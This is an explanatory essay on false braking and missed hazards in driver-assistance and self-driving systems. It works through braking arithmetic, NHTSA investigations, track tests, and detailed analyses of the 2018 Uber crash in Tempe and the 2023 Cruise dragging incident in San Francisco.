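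Metal reflects radar strongly, so a radar that measures height poorly can mistake a bridge, an overhead sign or a steel plate in the road for a stopped car. A camera can mistake a dark shadow with a hard edge for an obstacle. Oncoming traffic can also trigger false braking on bends, where two cars may briefly point straight at each other although both will follow the curve. If each travels at 30 metres a second and they are 60 metres apart, the calculated time to collision is one second.

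Engineers can make the system brake only when both sensors agree. This removes many false alarms, but the car then won't brake for an obstacle that only one sensor detects. Suppressing the braking can also keep the car from stopping in time for a real obstacle, as happened with Uber's test car in Tempe.

The choice is harder at higher speeds. A car travelling at speed v and decelerating at a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it must start braking for a stationary obstacle when the time to collision is v/(2a). With hard braking of 9 metres per second squared, that is 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 80 km/h. A driver who swerves at 5 metres per second squared can move 2 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds. At 40 km/h the system can therefore wait until steering would no longer help. At 80 km/h it has to brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle, and some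 drivers will have been about to do so. In those cases the sensors detected the object correctly, but the braking counts as a false alarm because no collision was coming.

### The car behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), 30 metres apart. The first brakes at 6 metres per second squared because of a shadow. The second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes equally hard and stops braking once the speeds match. The second car then repeats everything the first one did, 1.5 seconds later, so

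gap lost = speed lost by the first car × reaction time

One second of braking takes 6 metres a second off the first car's speed and 9 metres off the gap. Longer braking has these effects:

| Duration of false braking | Speed lost | Gap lost | Gap left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 s | 6 m/s | 9 m | 21 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 18 m | 12 m |
| 3 s | 18 m/s | 27 m | 3 m |
| 5 s (full stop) | 30 m/s | 45 m needed | collision |

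The cars collide if the false braking lasts longer than 3.3 seconds. If the first car brakes to a stop, the second hits it after 4.1 seconds, travelling 9 metres per second faster than the first.

The same false alarm can be harmless or deadly depending on what is following the car. If the road behind is empty, even a full stop may only annoy the driver. An alert driver following two seconds behind, which is 60 metres at 30 metres per second, can stop in time. A driver who is looking at a phone and reacts after 3 seconds would need a gap of 90 metres. A lorry that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared would need 82.5 metres even with an alert driver.

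Under Elkan's decision rule, the more harm a false alarm would do, the more probable a hazard must be before the car should brake. The earlier example put this threshold at 0.1%. If a lorry close behind makes a false alarm 111 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 10%. The lorry also makes a justified stop more dangerous, which raises the threshold further. A system that looks only ahead cannot make this adjustment. Its designers built it to predict a collision in front, although the decision to brake also depends on the risk of one behind.

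### Investigations into needless braking

In the best-documented American case, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y on 16 February 2022, after owners of cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years reported sudden slowing. The opening notice from NHTSA's defects office, *ODI Resume* (2022), listed 354 complaints and estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars.

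The inquiry lasted more than four years and by the end covered 695,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), owners had sent the agency 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted a combined 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. It identified no crashes or injuries. On 29 June 2026 it closed the inquiry without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that the closure was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

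Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles an hour at highway speed within one to three seconds. Many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. By the formula above, that loss of speed shortens the gap by 7 to 13 metres if the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds. This agrees with NHTSA's conclusion that the cars behind had not come close enough to cause a collision, though that conclusion would not hold for a car following 10 metres behind.

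These cars slowed while drivers were using adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. NHTSA treats this slowing as separate from automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning when it intervenes, though the distinction makes no difference to the driver behind.

In late 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a communication error in a test release of Full Self-Driving could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. Tesla corrected the fault with a software update.

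Other inquiries have been smaller or are still open. One titled "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking" ran from September 2023 to December 2024, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 69 complaints. In May 2023 the agency began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in their lane. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reported in November 2026 that this inquiry was still active.

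A complete stop causes the collision in the example above, so the 18 truck complaints may describe a greater danger than thousands of brief slowdowns. In 2024 NHTSA widened an inquiry into needless emergency braking in about 3 million Hondas, for which it had reports of crashes and injuries.

### What complaints cannot show

Investigators cannot calculate a type I rate from complaints alone, because they would also need to know how often the system judged a clear road to be clear, which owners do not report. Complaints do not give the number of false alarms either. Tesla's count was almost 22 times NHTSA's for the same cars, and many drivers presumably reported to neither.

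The trend over time is also hard to interpret. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021, 354 when it opened the inquiry (the closing document gives 314 for that date), and 758 on 4 May, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022). The total more than doubled in the eleven weeks after the opening, even though Tesla had released two updates in February and March intended to reduce the unexpected braking. But NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with publicity, including the 2021 recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. A driver who ignored a sudden slowdown in December might well have reported it in March after reading about the inquiry.

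Tesla had also stopped using radar in these cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. Its complaint and field data partly matched that change, as expected if radar had been helping to reject shadows, but publicity also affected the number of complaints in those months. Reported incidents later fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have caused the decline, although owners may also have grown used to the behaviour or tired of reporting it.

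The absence of crashes is stronger evidence, within limits. If all 25,900 reports described separate events and owners would have mentioned any crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about 1 in 8,600 events. The second assumption is weaker. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the police may record an ordinary rear-end collision caused by following too closely. If the following driver swerves and hits someone else, the driver in front may never find out.

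Drivers can also be wrong about whether the braking was needless, because they may not have seen what the sensors detected. A driver whose car correctly brakes for a pedestrian has no reason to complain to a regulator, so complaint files contain almost none of the system's successes.

### A steel plate and two parked cars

Regulators can instead test for false alarms on a track. FMVSS 127 contains two such tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In the first, the car drives towards a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, it drives between two stationary dummy cars that stand 4.5 metres apart. *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking* uses similar scenes for trucks and describes them as situations where systems typically suppress warnings and braking.

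Each test is run both without manual braking and with the test driver braking shortly before the plate or the gap. The second version is necessary because many systems strengthen the driver's braking when they predict a collision. In either version, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared, or roughly 40% of the braking in the example) to the deceleration that manual braking alone would produce.

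This limit applies to the peak force of the braking and ignores its duration. A system that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second fails, although it shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by only 9 metres. One that brakes at 0.24 g for four seconds stays below the limit but shortens the gap by 14 metres. The loss of gap is what matters to the driver behind, so a manufacturer that concentrates on the peak is solving a slightly different problem.

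The track also lacks most of the things that drivers complain about. The standard rules out testing under bridges or overhead signs, and in daylight the car may not drive towards or away from a low sun. The approach is straight, with no other objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. These conditions make the tests easier to repeat, but the truck drivers quoted by Land Line blamed guardrails on bends and the shadows of overpasses, neither of which would be on the track.

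A few successful runs are weak evidence that a car has no rare errors. A car that brakes for one steel plate in 100 would pass ten independent runs 90% of the time. The standard tests for misses much more thoroughly than for needless braking. The car must avoid a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and up to 100 km/h with some manual braking. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies that stand, walk along the road or cross it. Some of these pedestrian tests take place at night.

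Carmakers do not have to meet the standard yet. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and made technical corrections that November, then postponed the corrections in January 2025 under the new administration's freeze on regulations (NHTSA, 2025). The deadline for most manufacturers remained September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

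Those are misses, and the easiest way to reduce them is to brake on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. In the same proposal, the agency asks for data on false braking and its dangers. The proposal is not final, so the 2029 deadline still stands. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

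### Crashes prevented and crashes added

The campaigners have good evidence that emergency braking works. In 2025 PARTS, a research partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, published a study that matched equipment data for tens of millions of cars with police crash records. The partnership estimated that emergency braking prevents 49% of crashes in which a car hits the one in front. The effect rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction was only 9%.

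Such a figure leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits the braking car from behind. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates in 22 states for cars with optional collision warning and emergency braking and for the same models without them. The equipped cars hit the vehicle in front 50% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often.

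If a group of unequipped cars had 100 crashes of each kind, the equipped cars would have 50 of the first kind and 120 of the second. That is 30 fewer in total, so on these figures the benefit outweighs the harm. The 20 additional crashes cannot all be attributed to false alarms, because a driver may also hit a car that stops hard for a real obstacle, and police records do not show which stops were justified. Drivers who paid for the option may also have differed from those who did not.

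The main estimate of the US standard's benefit is a forecast. CBT News' *Automatic emergency braking to be mandatory under new NHTSA proposal* reported that, according to NHTSA, the rule could prevent 360 deaths a year. There is no comparable figure for deaths caused by needless braking.

Each false alarm should do less harm as more of the cars behind get emergency braking. If the second car in the example started braking after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5, it would need a gap of 15 metres to avoid a collision in a false stop, and it has 30. The lorry would still need 52.5 metres.

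## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

Engineers can reduce needless braking by making a car wait before it acts on an alarm. Uber had built such a delay into the experimental self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her at 39 miles an hour (17 metres a second).

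The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* trace what the software did.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The software found objects around the car by combining data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For instance, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and predicted that they would stay where they were.

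Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and started again. The car's log shows how often this happened to the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Earlier positions | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none yet | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | none yet | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | discarded | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | kept since 4.2 | along the next lane |
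| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other in turn | discarded at each change | stationary, or along the next lane when the label held |
| 2.6 | bicycle | discarded | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | kept since 2.6 | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | discarded | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | discarded | in the car's lane |

The radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second. Judging by the lane widths, she was walking at about 1.7 metres a second. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had tracked her for a full second, long enough to show that she was moving towards the car's lane. The software then changed her label from "other" to "vehicle" and discarded her earlier positions.

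A correct prediction even slightly later would have left enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped within that distance by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, less than a third of the braking possible on that road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. Because the software classified her as a stationary object, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds she was directly in front of the car and that plan had become impossible. The software detected an emergency only at that point.

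### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not tell the operator that the second had begun.

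Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause needless violent manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable. In a mailing-list post, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, the safety researcher Ladkin (2019) gives the risk of rear-end collisions as a technical reason for such a pause. Over the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The records do not show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

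After the one-second pause, the software braked at up to its limit if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. But if stopping in time already required more braking than the limit allowed, it would require even more a second later. The software could therefore brake hard after the pause only if the situation had improved, for example because the person had moved away. If the person stayed in front of the car, only the operator could brake hard.

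In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the pause. The following estimates, calculated from the recorded speeds, show what different responses at 1.2 seconds could have achieved:

| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---:|
| What the car did | 17 m/s |
| Braking at once, within Uber's limits | about 15 m/s |
| The same, but increasing the braking four times as fast | about 10 m/s |
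| The hardest braking possible on that road | stops about 1.5 m short |

The second row shows that the pause was only part of the problem. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, but only 1.2 seconds were left. With the faster increase in braking that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her with about a third of the energy.

The last row assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately, so the car might not have stopped in practice. The NTSB puts the last moment for full braking earlier, about two seconds before impact. It seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the time to impact, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed in the same time.

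The car never began emergency braking, although some accounts describe its response as late braking. The software planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether even that started before the operator took the wheel. Ladkin, relying on a press article published before the final report, wrote that emergency braking began 0.2 seconds before impact. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by advisers to the US government, describes a delay in starting to brake.

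Uber's rule treated every unavoidable collision as equally bad, so the car would not brake hard just to make one less severe. In terms of Elkan's decision rule, this set the benefit of partial braking to zero. A pedestrian hit at 10 metres a second is far more likely to survive than one hit at 17, so the rule left out much of the harm from a miss.

### What the changing labels hide

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, so a test that counted only sensor detections would have recorded a success. A test of whether the software recognised a hazard would have recorded more than four seconds of misses, followed by a correct alarm that came too late. These misses are type II errors, but they differ from a camera's failure to detect a grey van in fog because the sensors had already detected the woman.

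A confusion matrix with all four classes would show the classifier's errors as entries in the "pedestrian" row under "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". If an engineer merged the classes into "object" and "no object", these errors would all count as correct detections. Confusing "pedestrian" with "bicycle" was dangerous here because the software expected a bicycle to travel along its lane. Even in the full matrix, that error might look harmless, since a car must avoid both.

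Even the full matrix leaves out the order of the labels. Suppose a classifier labels a pedestrian "vehicle" in ten images and "other" in ten more. The counts are the same whether the label changes once or after every image. Uber's software would erase the pedestrian's earlier positions once in the first case and 19 times in the second.

These resets do not fully explain the wrong predictions. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label remained "bicycle", so the software kept her earlier positions. She walked nearly two metres sideways in that time, but the logged prediction that she would continue along the next lane did not change. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed her observed movement.

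The label "other" was a kind of abstention, because it meant that the classifier did not know what the object was. Abstention is useful only if the rest of the system responds with caution. Uber's software instead assumed that an unknown object would not move and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down when its vision system cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, which also gives it time to look again. If the object is unfamiliar and seems able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

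### Was it a type III error?

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross a road away from a crossing. This looks like a type III error, because the designers built software that predicted how road users would move if they behaved as expected, when they needed to know how people actually move. They should have noticed the difference, because Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, Uber's training had prepared its operators for such pedestrians, and operators reported meeting them routinely.

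The working test is to consider what a perfect classifier would have changed. The specified task was to tell vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and other objects apart. A perfect classifier would have labelled the woman a pedestrian throughout, so the software would have kept her earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could still use the person's observed speed to predict a path across the road as long as the label stayed the same. It would probably have predicted the collision several seconds ahead, when moderate braking was enough to avoid it. By this test, classification errors were the main cause of the crash.

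The answer is uncertain because the NTSB writes only that the software "might" predict such a path. It also writes that, because she was away from a crossing, the software never labelled her a pedestrian. If the designers had deliberately reserved that label for people near crossings, a perfect classifier would have labelled her something else, which would be a type III error. But the NTSB also describes, in the same report, what the software did with people it had labelled as pedestrians away from crossings, so the designers cannot have ruled out using the label there.

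The term "type III error" fits the path prediction better than the classifier. When the label was "bicycle", the software predicted where a typical bicycle in that lane would go. That prediction was reasonable, but the car needed to know where this particular object was going. Ladkin notes that because the software erased the object's earlier positions each time the label changed, it could not apply the simple rule of avoiding anything on a collision course, whatever it was. Applying a rule of that kind would have been the better task for the software.

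Adding a jaywalking goal alone would not have been enough, because the software would have assigned it only to objects it had labelled as pedestrians. The designers' omission and the classifier's errors made each other worse, so attributing the whole crash to a type III error would be misleading.

### Volvo's brakes and the operator

The Volvo had factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them.

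Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the car avoided the woman without help from the driver, because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace. The pedestrian function was also specified only for speeds up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was travelling slightly faster when braking would have begun. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, provides better evidence. It used the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy with a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

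Ladkin is less critical of the decision to switch off Volvo's system. If two safety systems run together, engineers have to check every combination of their states for dangerous interactions, which can be an enormous task. That is a good reason to run only one, but Uber's replacement was weaker. It could not brake as hard as Volvo's, and it would not brake at all just to make a collision less severe.

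The remaining safeguard was the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The pause could help only an operator who was already watching the road. Even an alert at its start would probably have come too late for the Uber operator, because it would have left only 1.2 seconds, and the driver in the earlier braking example needed 1.5 seconds just to react.

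Uber had made this less likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person who watched the software and noted unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The checks they did make had caught 18 people breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

The operator had also driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Better software therefore makes the human fallback less dependable, so engineers cannot treat the two as independent protections. If the software fails once in 10,000 trips and an attentive operator would miss one failure in ten, multiplying the two rates gives one accident in 100,000 trips. But if years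 without trouble have led the operator to stop watching, the true rate is closer to one in 10,000.

### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan at the time. The pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

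The NTSB put the operator first among the causes, even though the software had the woman in view for 5.6 seconds. It reasoned that developers must expect an experimental system to fail, so safety during testing depends on the other protections. On that view, the operator was there to catch errors like the classifier's. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person for a task that people are known to do badly, so the finding does little to excuse the design.

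Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then it had removed the one-second pause, and the car would brake in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point along the road. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

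Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the car would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking with more than four seconds left, which would have prevented the collision. The result is plausible, but it comes from Uber itself, and the engineers already knew what the software had to recognise.

Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms, but the cars were now driving at little more than half their former top speed. A slower car has more time to gather evidence before it must brake, so the problem the pause was meant to solve might return at higher speeds.

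### Wrong predictions in safety standards

The car's computers reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. This makes the crash a difficult case for traditional safety standards, which deal mainly with parts that break and programs that depart from their specification. In 2018 Jacobs examined two widely used standards, ISO 31000 on risk management and IEC 61508 on the functional safety of electronic systems. He concluded that neither addressed wrong predictions by a learning algorithm.

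*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by French researchers and companies including Airbus and Renault, gives two reasons why learned components are hard to certify. The first is that learning is a statistical process, while ordinary programs are essentially deterministic. The second is that a learned component's behaviour comes mostly from data instead of programmed instructions. An inspector can check an ordinary program by comparing its lines of code with written requirements, but a neural network has no line of code that defines what a pedestrian looks like.

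ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality" and attributes such hazards to insufficient performance, an insufficient specification or foreseeable misuse. Uber's unstable labels would count as insufficient performance, and the missing goal for jaywalkers as an insufficient specification. Engineers can therefore use the standard to record something close to a type III error, which they cannot do with a confusion matrix.

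Engineers who follow ISO 21448 should also look for hazardous situations they do not yet know about. Uber already knew about pedestrians away from crossings, since it trained its operators to expect them. Ladkin thought any competent search for hazards would have found both the missing category and the erased positions.

Two later documents deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI. Volvo's emergency braking could have played the second role in Uber's car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older functional-safety standard for cars, to AI components in road vehicles. It treats an inadequate output from such a component as a safety problem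 in its own right, so it covers the wrong predictions that Jacobs found missing. It is a preliminary ISO document that can later become a full standard.

These documents do not make the learned components reliable. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their training gives little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee the same performance in all conditions. Designers must therefore expect significant error rates and design the rest of the system to operate cautiously when a component's output is uncertain.

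They propose that engineers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. A person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road could be one scenario. Good results on thousands of ordinary pedestrians could then not offset failures in that scenario. A second team would write its own requirements and collect its own test data to avoid repeating the first team's omissions.

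The catalogue cannot contain situations nobody has thought of. For those, the National Academies want each component to have a detector that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the component's training data. Engineers can test such a detector only on unfamiliar objects they have already collected, and they cannot check before the system enters service whether those objects resemble the ones it will encounter.

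## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

Uber's test car in Tempe had an operator on board to take over when the software failed. By 2023 Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was running robotaxis without human drivers, so its software also had to control what a car did after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

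Cruise (2024) released two reports on the crash in a filing to a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did, using data supplied by Cruise. Many passages about the software are blacked out in the published copy of Exponent's report. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

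### Two impacts and two stops

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, the robotaxi in the lane nearer the kerb. After the light changed, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, carried her forward on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

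The times below, from Exponent, count from the robotaxi's first contact with her:

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's software |
|---:|---|---|
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her | tracks both, predicts that neither will enter its path |
| about −2 to −0.3 | she tumbles and falls | tracks and classifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | she lands about 6.5 metres ahead | does not brake |
| −0.25 | | detects occupied space, starts to brake and steer right |
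| 0 | the robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | detects a collision, classifies it as a side impact |
| 0.23 | the left front wheel runs over her | anti-lock braking activates |
| 1.78 | the car stops | |
| 1.83 | the car sets off again | begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | her body resists the car's motion | traction control activates |
| 5.8 | | detects a mismatch in wheel rotation, orders a stop |
| 8.8 | the car stops for good | |

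Between the two stops the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

### How the errors led to one another

The software first stopped tracking the woman reliably as she tumbled. It braked because it still detected something ahead, but it no longer had an accurate position for her.

The collision detector used the pedestrian's position, taken from the object tracks just before the impact, to work out which side of the car had made contact. By then she was so low and close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car and reported a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

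The reported location determined what the car did next. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software selected a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have kept it where it was. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. On Exponent's account, either locating the impact correctly or having a correct map would therefore have prevented the dragging.

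The software could still have corrected the mistake, because the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. It briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so the detection did not stop the car.

The wheel sensors finally detected that the left rear wheel, where the pedestrian was caught, was turning differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. Exponent calls the resulting stop immediate, though it took three seconds. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, without this stop the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to pull over. The stop resembles Mosteller's version of the type III error, in which a tester reaches the right decision for the wrong reason.

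### A collision of the wrong class

The dragging began after the software detected the collision within a fraction of a second but misclassified which side of the car was hit. This error was neither a miss nor a false alarm, so, as in Tempe, it appears only in a confusion matrix with finer classes, here front, rear, left and right.

Mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact is also much more dangerous than the reverse, because the car may then drive over the person it has just hit. If the detector mistakes a side impact for a frontal one, the car stays where it is and blocks a lane.

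After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Exponent therefore concludes that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the pull-over, although the inaccurate track did. Better recognition of pedestrians would not by itself have changed the response, because the software was already applying its rules for a collision with a person, and those rules still allowed the car to move.

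Under Elkan's decision rule, if dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane while a remote employee checks the cameras, the car should stay put whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The software probably could not justify a probability that low just after the car had hit an unidentified object that might be a person.

### Clearing the road as the wrong problem

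By the working test for type III errors, this was mainly a classification error. The detector's task was to locate the impact, and if it had done so perfectly, it would have reported a frontal impact and the car would have stayed still.

Locating the contact was nevertheless a poor substitute for detecting whether anyone lay under or against the car. A cyclist who hits the side of a car may fall in front of its rear wheels. A detector could correctly report a side impact, and the car could then run the cyclist over while pulling out of traffic. That would be a type III error, because the designers had chosen the wrong question. The October crash exposed this weakness in the design, even though the dragging began because the system got the location of the contact wrong.

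After a minor collision, a car should normally clear the road, because a stationary car can cause another collision or delay an ambulance. Stranded robotaxis can also obstruct traffic across a city, as they did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Cruise had already drawn criticism for cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But the benefit of clearing a lane a few seconds sooner is small compared with the harm of moving with a person under the car.

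Cruise described the pull-over as a way to reach a "minimal risk condition". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines this as a low-risk operating condition that a car adopts automatically when its driving system fails or a human does not respond to a request to take over. Neither had happened when the robotaxi set off again. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the recommended practice behind the term, defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. By that definition, the robotaxi had arguably reached a minimal risk condition at its first stop, then left it to try to reach a better one.

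Despite the name, the software had not compared the risks of all the available actions and chosen the lowest. It could not have done so without knowing where the woman was. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car.

He also thinks the car should have waited for remote staff. They connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but it had set off after less than two. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the robotaxi's bonnet, and bumps could be seen and heard. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these notes. If they are accurate, waiting a few seconds might have been enough, provided the operators had the authority to keep the car still and understood what they were seeing.

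### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the woman, and she landed in its lane exactly 0.78 seconds before contact. Koopman is right that an immediate response would have prevented the impact, but the robotaxi would have had to brake the instant she landed, with no time to recognise her.

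His case is stronger if the car reacts to earlier events. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left 2.1 seconds to decide to brake. Exponent writes that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first, but its published figures suggest that the car could have avoided it.

Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumes a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, followed by 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available. This seems to repeat the NTSB's mistake about stopping time in its Tempe calculation. By Exponent's limit of 0.78 seconds, a driver in the same car who reacted to the Nissan's collision within 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time. Most of the assumed reaction times are longer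 than that, so the conclusion about human drivers may still hold, but by a narrower margin.

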